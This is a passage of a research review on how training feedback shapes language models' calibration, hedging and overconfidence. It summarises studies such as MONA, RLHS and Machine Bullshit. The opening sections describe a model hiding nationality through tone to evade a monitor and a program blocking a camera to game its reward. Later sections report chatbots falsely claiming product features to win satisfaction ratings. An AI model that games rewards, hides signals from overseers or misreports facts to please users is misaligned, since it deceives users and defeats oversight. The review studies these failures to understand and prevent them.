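In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without stating the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve it using only the rewritten text. By design, nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it wrote that the same finances needed "careful consideration". The MONA model did about as well as is possible without nationality, and switching the applicant's nationality had little effect on its performance.

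The third setting was a small grid in which a program pushes boxes into a hole while a camera watches. The designers wanted it to push in one box, but it could earn more by blocking the camera and pushing in two. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used the released results of a neural network version to confirm the difference between ordinary training and MONA. Under ordinary training, the program blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes in 91.5% of runs. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it never did this and completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

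Real overseers are imperfect. Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the overseer's judgement in the grid and could still get good behaviour without hacking, although the program then had to plan a few more steps ahead itself. When Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples, the best version also never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and a program that mostly fails has few chances to cheat. The result is therefore little evidence about whether learned approval is safe, but it suggests that a poor overseer can leave a model with too little to learn from.

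MONA's protection depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the rewritten application. Hidden signals about nationality returned because they helped the copy earn a higher reward. The researchers warn that a prediction market could cause the same problem. Traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the trick without understanding it.

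This restriction conflicts with the advice to give graders as much later evidence as possible. The conflict is small for a pure forecast. Predicting a rival's sales doesn't change them, so the grader can safely look at first-quarter sales. But for advice and long tasks, the model's actions can shape the later evidence.

MONA also limits the model to plans whose value the overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players, so a human overseer would probably not have approved it, but it turned out to be brilliant. Likewise, if a forecasting model has a sound but unfamiliar reason to say 90%, and the overseer can't follow it, the overseer will favour a figure closer to their own estimate. Training that protects against gaming can therefore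 teach the model to hedge. The researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, when developers could still detect and correct reward hacking.

### Graders that know less than the model

The case for early feedback is weakest where it assumes that the grader has all of the model's evidence. Developers can give the grader the same documents and search results as the model. For forecasts based on public news, a market price comes close to an informed grader because traders can read that news too, and researchers have trained forecasters on such prices. But a capable model also draws on knowledge from its earlier training and makes inferences that a weaker grader might miss. A grader who has the shop trial but can't interpret it is in much the same position as one who never received it.

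Language models that act as graders may also fail to update their estimates correctly. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether changes in models' beliefs could be predicted from their starting beliefs, which the law of iterated expectations rules out when updating is correct. It covered six models from 2024 and 2025, using forecasting questions, debates about values and decisions on academic papers. When the models reasoned step by step, high starting estimates tended to rise relative to low ones in 51 of 54 set-ups. The effect in forecasting was small: if two starting forecasts were 50 percentage points apart, a typical reasoning step widened the gap by about two points. A grader with this bias that started from the model's own estimate would reward slight exaggeration instead of hedging. The study examined only how models reason on their own, not how they respond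 to new outside evidence such as sales figures.

When a grader is much less capable than the model it grades, its scores can be worse than useless. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to deceive, then asked smaller models to judge the answers. When the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge's scores predicted honesty less well than random guessing. Because these models were trying to mislead the judge, the result is a warning about hard cases and doesn't measure how reliable ordinary grading is.

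The same researchers tested a reward that doesn't need a well-informed grader. A small model estimates how likely another model's answer is, both before and after reading the answer being evaluated. If the probability rises from 10% to 40%, the evaluated answer scores ln(0.4/0.1), or about 1.39. An honest, informative answer should help more than a vague one in predicting what other models say, including their mistakes.

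Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to give deceptive answers, then retrained it with this reward. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the model producing the reward had only 135 million parameters, and it worked better than using a judge model with 7 billion. The questions came from subjects such as mathematics, medicine and law and had known answers, so the experiment did not test forecasts. The proof that the reward favors honesty assumes that the models don't collude and that they either share the same starting beliefs or form a large and varied group.

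## The case that early feedback teaches overconfidence

A confident or optimistic answer can raise the grader's expectations and earn its reward before events can contradict it. The argument that early feedback teaches hedging leaves out this effect because it is based on a grader whose opinion is fixed.

Suppose a grader knows nothing about the coffee machine, accepts whatever probability the model reports, and revises it after the first quarter's sales. The penalty is again the squared distance between the model's answer and the grader's final estimate. If the model reports its true estimate of 90%, the grader ends up at 93.1% or 85.7%, and the expected penalty is about 0.0013. If it reports 99%, the grader ends up at 99.3% or 98.5%, and the expected penalty is about 0.00002. The same sales figures move an extreme estimate less than a moderate one, so the model minimizes its expected penalty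 by reporting certainty. An informed grader would end up at 93.1% or 85.7% whatever the model reported.

Helpfulness ratings can reward exaggeration more directly. A shop owner who hopes to sell the machine may enjoy reading that success is nearly certain, or take a confident tone as a sign of expertise.

### Raters and reward models that mark down uncertainty

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, concluded that RLHF makes language models less likely to express uncertainty. They prompted GPT-3 and Llama 2 models to state their confidence in their answers. Versions without RLHF expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, and versions with RLHF did the opposite. They then used a public reward model to score differently worded answers to questions about capital cities. Plain wording ("It's...") scored 4.03 on average, certain wording ("I'm sure it's...") 0.82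 and uncertain wording −1.86.

Zhou and colleagues also examined the preference data behind that reward model. Uncertain expressions appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so the raters disliked doubt but didn't favor explicit certainty either. They preferred plain statements, which readers already take as confident. In a trivia game that the researchers ran with 25 people, players relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers marked as certain. They looked up about 90% of the answers marked as uncertain.

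The gap in the preference data is only about half a percentage point, and raters may have had good reasons for it. When the researchers gave models exam questions, 53% of the answers that expressed certainty were right, compared with 32% of those that expressed doubt. A rater who knew nothing about the subject would therefore choose correct answers more often by preferring the confident ones.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by keeping the answer the same and changing only the stated confidence. They took about 3,000 prompts from RewardBench, a test set that pairs a better answer with a worse one, and added a random confidence score that was either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). The reward model ArmoRM preferred the high-confidence copy of the better answer 97% of the time and of the worse answer 87% of the time. Without confidence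 scores, it chose the better answer in 92% of pairs. When the worse answer had high confidence and the better one low, it chose the worse one 59% of the time. The bias was much weaker in Tulu 2 DPO, a language model that can also serve as a reward model, which preferred the high-confidence copy in about 60% of pairs with identical answers.

### Two corrections to the reward

Leng and colleagues propose two ways to remove this bias from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on examples that contain a better and a worse answer, each in a high-confidence and a low-confidence version. The reward model learns to score the high-confidence version higher when the answer is the better one, and the low-confidence version higher when it is the worse one. Before this training, one reward model scored the high-confidence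 version of the worse answer higher in 94% of cases. Afterward, it did so in 38%.

The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes how developers use its scores. The algorithm removes the confidence statement, scores the bare answer, and compares that score with a running average of recent ones. The final reward is

*r* + 2(*r* − *m*)(*s* − 0.5)

where *r* is the score of the bare answer, *m* is the running average and *s* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 2. An answer that scores 3 earns 3.8 if the model states 90% confidence and 2.2 if it states 10%. An answer that scores 1 earns 0.2 with 90% confidence and 1.8 with 10%. Confidence therefore pays only when the reward model likes the answer more than usual.

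The researchers trained two small models with each method and tested them on six sets of questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Across the 24 comparisons with ordinary PPO, PPO-M had a lower expected calibration error in 23 and PPO-C in all 24, usually with similar accuracy. For a Llama 3 model answering commonsense questions directly, the error fell from 0.173 to 0.121 with PPO-M and to 0.046 with PPO-C. Some errors remained very large, however. When the same model answered school mathematics problems without showing its work, its error with PPO-C was 0.80. Only about 10% of its answers were right, so it was still very confident in wrong ones.

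Both methods teach the model to be confident when the reward model scores its answer highly, without using outcomes. That score is a reasonable guide to correctness on exam questions, but without data from the shop trial, a reward model has no good basis for giving a high score to a 90% forecast for the coffee machine. PPO-C improved calibration in these experiments, but its reward isn't a proper scoring rule. The reward changes linearly with stated confidence, so a model that fully maximized its expected reward would always state 0% or 100%.

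### Newer tests, and some that point the other way

Raters may stop marking down answers that express doubt once they can check whether the answers are correct. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave human judges questions, reference answers and a model's answers to mark. The judges' accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers and 87.0% for the same answers with uncertain wording. The test was small, with 100 questions and three judges for each type of wording.

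Language models did worse with the same help. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of the correct answers in one set when they were worded plainly, but only 73.7% when they were worded uncertainly. A small Llama 3 model's acceptance rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8%, but GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more answers when the wording was uncertain. Most of the judges also marked down answers that expressed certainty, though less severely. All of these models are now old, and the larger ones were generally less sensitive to wording.

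More recent data on human votes shows a modest preference for confidence. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) had a language model label which of two answers showed more of some trait, then compared the labels with people's votes. Their measure multiplies the share of pairs that differ in the trait by the agreement between labels and votes beyond chance. If half of all pairs differ in confidence, and voters choose the more confident answer in 60% of those, agreement beyond chance is 0.2 and the measure is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. In data from Chatbot Arena, confident statements also scored 0.10, almost as high as factual correctness at 0.11, while admitting limitations or uncertainty scored −0.05. These are correlations, and some of the preference for confidence may be a preference for correct answers.

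In an experiment reported in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), participants decided whether to accept an AI's answers without knowing whether its hedges were warranted. When the researchers hedged only the wrong answers, acceptance of those answers fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct answers barely changed. In a second version, the AI's own uncertainty determined which answers were hedged, and about 31% of the hedges were on correct answers. People accepted 49% of these correct answers, compared with 87% without the hedge. None of the differences in the second version was statistically significant, but they suggest that a model trained on acceptance would lose reward for hedging answers that later prove correct.

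Reward models may still favour vague answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to research questions so that they made many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. On average, the four reward models favoured the vague versions more than people did, as did the three language models acting as judges. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. The researchers suggest that vague statements are harder to prove wrong, so raters may have penalized them less in the training data.

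This can be consistent with the findings on uncertain wording, because an answer can be both vague and confident. "The machine is well placed to perform strongly in its category" expresses no doubt and fits almost any sales figure. Training with such a reward model could remove phrases like "I'm not sure" while making the forecasts vaguer.

Developers can also tell graders to give credit for doubt. A grading prompt in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 5. An entirely wrong answer gets 1 if it is confident and 2 if it is unconfident, while "I don't know" gets 3. The grader has to know the right answer to apply this scale, and nobody knows it while a forecast is still open.

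### Feedback before and after the consequences

*RLHS* is the closest direct comparison of rewards given before and after people discover the consequences of an answer. It values a conversation in two ways. The *foresight value* is how well a person expects things to turn out, based on what they believe after the conversation. The *hindsight value* is how well things turn out on average when a separate model of the world, which has not seen the conversation, generates the consequences. The conversation can affect both values by influencing what the person does, but false hopes raise only the foresight value.

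The main experiment simulates a shop with ten kinds of product. A customer must choose among three options and has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television. The chatbot has a table listing eight features of each option, some marked "not specified". The customer can't see the table and has to ask the chatbot.

The researchers measured the customer's *true utility*. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. In one example, the customer needs an 8K television. Two 8K sets cost $1,860 and $1,438, and a third set costs $1,010, but its resolution isn't listed. If the third set isn't 8K, buying it scores −1, while the $1,438 set scores 1 and the $1,860 set about 0.77. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that the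 $1,010 set had 8K, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 set.

The chatbots were Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion. A larger model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion, played the customer, judged the service and simulated the consequences. Under immediate feedback, it compared two conversations and chose the one with the service it rated higher. Under *partial hindsight*, it received information about whether the purchase met the requirement before choosing. Each version used 10,000 comparisons for training.

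As training on immediate feedback continued, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. For Llama 2 trained with PPO, the average satisfaction rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility ended at −0.71, worse than if customers had bought nothing. Partial hindsight produced a lower rating, 0.41, but a higher true utility, 0.18. When the researchers replaced the large simulator with the chatbot's own smaller model, true utility was still positive, at 0.12. Llama 3 showed the same pattern when recommending restaurants and online courses.

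*RLHS* also proves a limit on the error from judging outcomes too early. The error in comparing two outcomes is at most γ^(*N*+1)*R*/(1 − γ), where each step counts γ times as much as the one before, rewards span a range *R*, and the evaluator sees *N* steps ahead. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the limit falls from 18 with no hindsight to about 0.09 after 50 steps. The proof assumes that evaluators judge what they have seen accurately, apart from random error in their choices.

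In one study, 200 people shopped with a Llama 3 chatbot trained on one of the two types of feedback. They rated it from 1 to 5 right after choosing, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement.

| | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their purchase | 64% | 23% |

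The two chatbots received nearly the same first ratings, so a developer who relied on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the one that served customers better.

Hindsight helps only with what evaluators can see. In one failure, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight recommended one for $950 and said no other option qualified, although a $770 dishwasher did. The $950 dishwasher met the requirement, so an evaluator who learned only about that product would have had no reason to complain.

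*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports a similar pattern in simulated sales, elections and social media. Models that learned from the audience's feedback performed better and also showed more misaligned behaviour.

### From known facts to uncertain forecasts

The main experiments in *RLHS* used a language model in place of customers and evaluators in both training and testing, but this is probably not a serious weakness. In a separate test, the large model preferred the same store as the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. In the 200-person study, real people also did better with the chatbot trained on hindsight.

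A bigger difference is that the chatbot usually had the right answer in its table. Saying that a 4K television has 8K misreports a known fact, whereas a forecaster who overstates the chance of success exaggerates a probability. Training could encourage a model to misreport facts it has been given without also making it exaggerate probabilities.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, examined cases closer to a forecast. It used three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios. In one, a table given to the chatbot showed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted. In another, the table showed that the product lacked the feature, and in the third it left the matter open. Before training on immediate feedback, Llama 3 claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9% of the open cases. After training, it did so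 in 84.5%, and the share in which it admitted that it didn't know fell from 62.3% to 9.7%. Missing information didn't make the chatbot cautious. It also became more likely to claim the feature when the table showed that the product lacked it, with such claims rising from 11.8% to 67.9% of those cases.

Liang and colleagues estimated what the models believed from the probabilities they gave to multiple-choice answers. Training changed these beliefs much less than it changed the models' claims, so the models seem to have kept most of their information but stopped reporting it faithfully. According to a language model's ratings of the conversations, the chatbot made unverified claims 55.6% more often after training, but it also used vague qualifiers such as "may help in some cases" 26.8% more often. These two figures are less reliable than the counts of false claims because people often disagreed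 with one another about such labels.

The false claims also tended to be in the product's favor. In the open cases, claims that the product *lacked* the feature fell from 16.8% to 5.8%. This is optimism, which affects calibration differently from overconfidence. If an optimistic forecaster raises the forecast for one product from 80% to 90% and for another from 10% to 40%, the first moves away from 50% and the second moves toward it. In a test of only the second forecast, the change would look like hedging.

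Simulated hindsight would protect a forecaster less than it protected the shop's customers. The simulator in *RLHS* could look up whether a television had 8K, but no simulator can look up sales two years ahead. It can only draw possible results from its own forecast, so this is still early feedback, although the model can't persuade the grader. If the simulator has no information about the shop trial, the coffee machine will succeed in half of its simulated futures. The model would then get its best average Brier score on those results by answering 50%.

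### When persuasion outweighs the pull toward the base rate

Persuasion should matter most when graders trust the model's answer and can't easily check it. We can use the coffee machine example to see how much trust this takes. Suppose the grader's estimate is a weighted average of the model's answer and the grader's own estimate from the first quarter's sales. The grader's own estimate is 60% after a good quarter and 40% after a bad one. The penalty is the squared distance between the model's answer and the weighted average. The grader also slightly prefers good news, which adds 0.02 times the stated probability to the reward. Raising the answer from 50% to 90% therefore adds only 0.008 to the reward through this preference.

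If the weight on the model's answer is *t*, the expected penalty shrinks by a factor of (1 − *t*)². At a weight of 80%, it is only one twenty-fifth of what it would be if the grader ignored the answer, but the bonus stays the same. The best answer is 0.516 + 0.01/(1 − *t*)², up to a maximum of 1:

| Weight on the model's answer | Best answer when the evidence justifies 90% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 52.6% |
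| 50% | 55.6% |
| 80% | 76.6% |
| 90% | 100% |

The model hedges until the weight reaches about 84% and exaggerates above that. If the liking for good news were stronger, the model would start exaggerating at a lower weight.

Both distortions can occur together. With a weight of 80%, the best answer is 73.4% for a product whose evidence justifies only 10%, and 76.6% for one whose evidence justifies 90%. The first answer is too optimistic, the second is too cautious, and they barely differ. If the grader rewarded confidence in either direction instead of good news, the best answer for the first product would be 23.4%.

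An analyst who follows the coffee market and has the latest sales figures would probably give the model's answer little weight. The customers in *RLHS* relied almost entirely on the chatbot, because it was their only source of information about the products' features. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar market and rates the reply immediately is in much the same position.

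## How fine-tuning changes calibration

Most before-and-after comparisons find that fine-tuning makes language models more confident. But nearly all of them use exam questions or trivia instead of forecasts, and the result depends on how researchers measure confidence.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose someone asks whether the coffee machine will succeed, and the model gives the token "Yes" a *token probability* of 0.97. The same model might write "Yes, I'm about 70% sure", and the 70% is its *stated confidence*. The model's design doesn't force the two numbers to agree. Users and raters normally see only the words, while most studies comparing models before and after fine-tuning measure token probabilities.

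### GPT-4 and the first comparisons

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the model before and after post-training, the process that turns a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant. The comparison used part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The base model's probabilities for the letters A to D closely matched how often each was right, but post-training made the match much worse. The report also warns that after RLHF, models may become too cautious, "refusing innocuous requests or excessively hedging". The same training can therefore distort a model's token probabilities and make its wording more hesitant.

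*Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) compared Llama base models with fine-tuned versions on seven sets of questions. Every fine-tuned model had a higher calibration error than its base model.

He and colleagues also found that base models can give an answer a low probability because they are unsure of the reply format, not the answer. A base model may be 70% sure of option A but only 20% likely to begin its reply with a letter, so it gives the token "A" a probability of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. With five worked examples in the prompt, the base models learned the format and their probabilities were well calibrated. Ideally, fine-tuning would also teach the format without changing the model's confidence in the answer. But they found that this confidence rose at each stage they tested, both when models learned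 from example answers and when they learned from preferences, whether or not accuracy improved.

In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found that fine-tuned models' stated confidence was often better calibrated than their token probabilities. On trivia questions, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for token probabilities. On science questions, ChatGPT's stated confidence was only slightly better (0.234 against 0.256), but its error fell to 0.065 when they asked for four possible answers with a probability for each.

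Stated confidence was not always better than token probabilities. Claude 1's stated confidence was worse on the science questions. For Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, stated confidence had the lower calibration error on trivia but was a poorer guide to which answers to trust. Several companies didn't publish token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated them roughly by asking each question ten times and counting how often the most common answer appeared. They measured stated confidence only after fine-tuning, so we can't tell from their results whether fine-tuning improved it.

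### Stated confidence before and after

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured both kinds of confidence before and after. They used MMLU questions and six pairs of base and fine-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They also tested the fine-tuned models with and without the chat format, which marks some text as the user's and some as the assistant's. Averaged over the six pairs, the calibration errors were:

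| | Token probabilities | Stated percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Fine-tuned, without chat format | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Fine-tuned, with chat format | 0.22 | 0.61 |

Both measures got worse, and most of the decline came from the fine-tuning itself. Stated confidence also looks far worse calibrated than token probabilities here, the opposite of what Tian and colleagues found, but the tests differed. Tian and colleagues asked models how sure they were of answers they had chosen, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a separate percentage for each of four options, three of which were wrong. A model that said 80% every time would have an error of 0.55, because only 25% of the options are correct. The test therefore partly measures how readily a model endorses any answer it is shown.

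Base models are not very good at stating their confidence either. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites findings that the models' stated confidence levels cluster around a few values and distinguish right answers from wrong ones less well than their token probabilities do.

Some of the overconfidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. In tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the fine-tuned models stated confidence 18 percentage points higher on average when an answer was in the assistant's part of the conversation than when the same answer was in the user's part. Moving the answer to the user's part reduced the calibration error by a similar amount, without any retraining.

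### Confident errors and the chat format

The average error can hide how often a model is both wrong and nearly certain. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) averaged the token probabilities in each answer to 22,267 trivia and general-knowledge questions, then counted the wrong answers that scored at least 0.95. Five base models gave between 38 and 104 of these answers each. Their fine-tuned versions gave between 560 and 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many. Asking again often failed to expose the mistake, because the fine-tuned models kept giving the same false answer in 68% of these cases.

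For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the calibration error rose from 0.018 to 0.262. Some of this increase came from lower accuracy. All five fine-tuned models were about 8 to 11 percentage points less accurate than their base models, which widens the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence stays the same.

The chat format also mattered more than the paper suggests. Huang and colleagues gave three of the fine-tuned models exactly the same plain prompts as the base models, and counted the near-certain errors again:

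| | Base model | Fine-tuned, plain prompt | Fine-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

The researchers attribute most of the increase to changes inside the model. But without the chat format, only about half of the increase remained for Mistral, a third for Qwen and 15% for Llama. Fine-tuning still multiplied these errors by at least four under identical prompts, so it does have a real effect, but the chat format accounts for much of the reported increase.

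### Matching frequencies or maximizing reward

Suppose a model is given many questions for which, based on the information available to it, option A is right 70% of the time and option B 30%. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss on each question is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule, so the average loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7.

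Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward uses the same correct answers to score the model's picks, giving one point for each right answer. If A is right 70% of the time and the other answer is right the rest of the time, a model that picks A with probability *p* earns 0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*), or 0.3 + 0.4*p*, on average. This is highest when *p* is 1. A penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour can keep *p* below 1, but the reward is still higher at 1 than at 0.7.

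Training on preferences can have a similar effect. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to *preference collapse*. If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, a model trained on their choices may give the preferred answer far more than 70% of the time. The researchers argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice exam questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter.

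Researchers tested four models that had been trained with RLHF or direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The models' calibration errors ranged from 0.142 to 0.201. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 3,000 exam questions with correct answers. On new questions of the same kind, the errors fell to 0.024–0.065, and accuracy rose slightly. Making all of a model's probabilities less extreme by one common factor, without retraining, reduced the errors only to 0.060–0.113.

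These four models aren't typical, because Xiao and colleagues chose them for their poor calibration. They found that Meta's own fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B was decently calibrated. They also trained a model only to reduce its calibration error, with no reward for accuracy. It learned to hedge completely, drifting toward random guessing, with a calibration error near zero and an accuracy of 25% on questions with four options.

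### Three kinds of training on the same questions

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained copies of one Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters in three ways, using the same data. Averaged over seven tasks, from news classification to school mathematics, the results were:

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
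| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The last column is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. For free-form answers, the confidence came from asking the model whether its own answer was correct and reading the token probabilities for "Yes" and "No".

Calibration error fell under both GRPO and DPO, and only DPO made the ranking worse, although Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that both methods "degraded confidence reliability". They attribute the lower error to better accuracy. If a model always gives 95% confidence and its accuracy rises from 78% to 81%, the gap between the two shrinks. Alibaba had already trained the starting model with GRPO, so the experiment can't show what reinforcement learning does to a well-calibrated base model. It is better evidence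 that supervised fine-tuning can correct an already overconfident model.

Repairing the model's calibration with supervised fine-tuning let developers control how often a system searched for information. The researchers built a system that looked up documents whenever the model's confidence in an answer fell below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of trivia questions that triggered a search only from 25% to 31%, because few answers had intermediate confidence. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%.

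### Confidence after reasoning

Calibration is harder to measure in models that reason before they answer. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, a study from Amazon's AWS AI Labs, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues trained three small Qwen3 models to answer commonsense questions and flag unsafe content. The smallest model's calibration error on commonsense questions fell from 0.299 to 0.074 with supervised fine-tuning, but only to 0.244 with GRPO. GRPO raised accuracy more, from 67% to 74%, compared with 69% for supervised fine-tuning.

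Part of this contrast arises because the supervised models answered immediately, while the GRPO models wrote out their reasoning first. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 reasoned answers to each question from the untrained models. In at least 94% of these answers, the token probability of the final choice exceeded 0.99, so reinforcement learning had almost no cautious answers to reinforce.

They then replaced the models' reasoning with reasoning from another question that supported a different answer. The models switched to that answer in 92% to 100% of cases and were still almost certain. Once the reasoning has reached a conclusion, the final token mostly copies it. The token's probability therefore reflects how clearly the reasoning points to an answer, and gives little indication of whether the reasoning is sound.

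The researchers changed the final token's training target to full confidence when the answer was right and equal probabilities across all the options when it was wrong. The smallest model's error on commonsense questions fell from 0.244 to 0.160, and its accuracy was the same as with ordinary GRPO. This target still leaves some overconfidence. For a yes-or-no question that the model gets right 70% of the time, the average target is 0.85 (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5).

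Confidence earlier in the reasoning may be more informative. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems and measured their confidence by how concentrated their token probabilities were at different points. Before it began reasoning, the version trained with reinforcement learning tended to be more confident on problems it would fail. However, its average confidence over the whole solution was useful for choosing among solutions. A vote among only its most confident 10% of solutions was 62.8% accurate, compared with 57.4% for a vote among all of them. The same filter lowered the accuracy of the version trained with supervised fine-tuning from 59.8% to 54.4%. These tests measure whether confidence separates good solutions from bad ones, which is different from calibration, but they suggest that the training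 methods shouldn't be ranked by a single number.

### Tests that reward guessing

Right-or-wrong scoring also discourages a model from admitting that it doesn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer, a blank or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. Guessing therefore never scores worse than abstaining on average, and it scores better if the guess has any chance of being right.

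"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but "I don't know" could still score lower than a fairly good answer containing false claims. Developers compete on benchmarks and choose training methods that raise their scores, so the grading can influence training even though benchmark scores are not themselves training rewards.

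In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. A model can make this kind of error without giving any date a high probability. If it has no idea of the date, it could spread its probability evenly over the year, be perfectly calibrated, and still write a specific date because it has to write something, leaving the reader with no sign of its doubt.

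Kalai and colleagues propose putting a confidence target in the question. For example, the instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, and explain that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and "I don't know" earns 0. For a target *t*, the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*). A model that is 80% sure should answer, because it expects to earn 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. One that is 60% sure expects −0.6 and should say that it doesn't know. The rule separates justified doubt from hedging, because a model that says "I don't know" when it is 80% sure gives up an expected 0.2 points.

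The paper makes a mathematical argument and surveys benchmarks, but it does not test experimentally whether changing the scoring changes a model. Still, the incentive it describes would make a model answer an unqualified "success" about the coffee machine when the evidence gives only a 51% chance of success. Preference training can strengthen this incentive when reward models score confident wording higher.

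### Opposite shifts in different model families

The studies described so far all suggest that fine-tuning makes models more confident or only partly corrects their overconfidence. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) found that it can also move stated probabilities in opposite directions in different model families. They wrote 60 scenarios without known outcomes, such as whether a student will pass an exam. For each one, they asked a model separately for the probability of success and the probability of failure, which should add up to 100%.

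The score is the model's estimated chance of success minus the chance of success implied by its estimate for failure. If a model gives the coffee machine a 60% chance of success and, asked separately, a 55% chance of failure, the second answer implies a 45% chance of success, so the score is +15. Cho and Koshiyama call positive scores optimistic and negative ones pessimistic.

These names are misleading because the score is the sum of the two estimates minus 100. It would also be +15 if the model gave success 55% and failure 60%. In the paper's opening example, a model gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, which is optimistic but scores −15. The test is better understood as measuring whether a model's two estimates add up to more or less than 100%.

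The comparison covered eleven pairs of base and fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning lowered the score in all five Qwen pairs, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and raised it in all four Llama pairs, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. It also raised the score by 53.5 points in the one Gemma pair and lowered it by 2.8 points in the one Mistral pair. A score closer to zero means a more consistent model, so fine-tuning made some models more consistent and others less. Qwen3 14B went from +16.1 to almost exactly zero, but Qwen3 1.7B went from −12.4 to −21.4 and Llama 3.1 8B went from +1.9 to +21.9.

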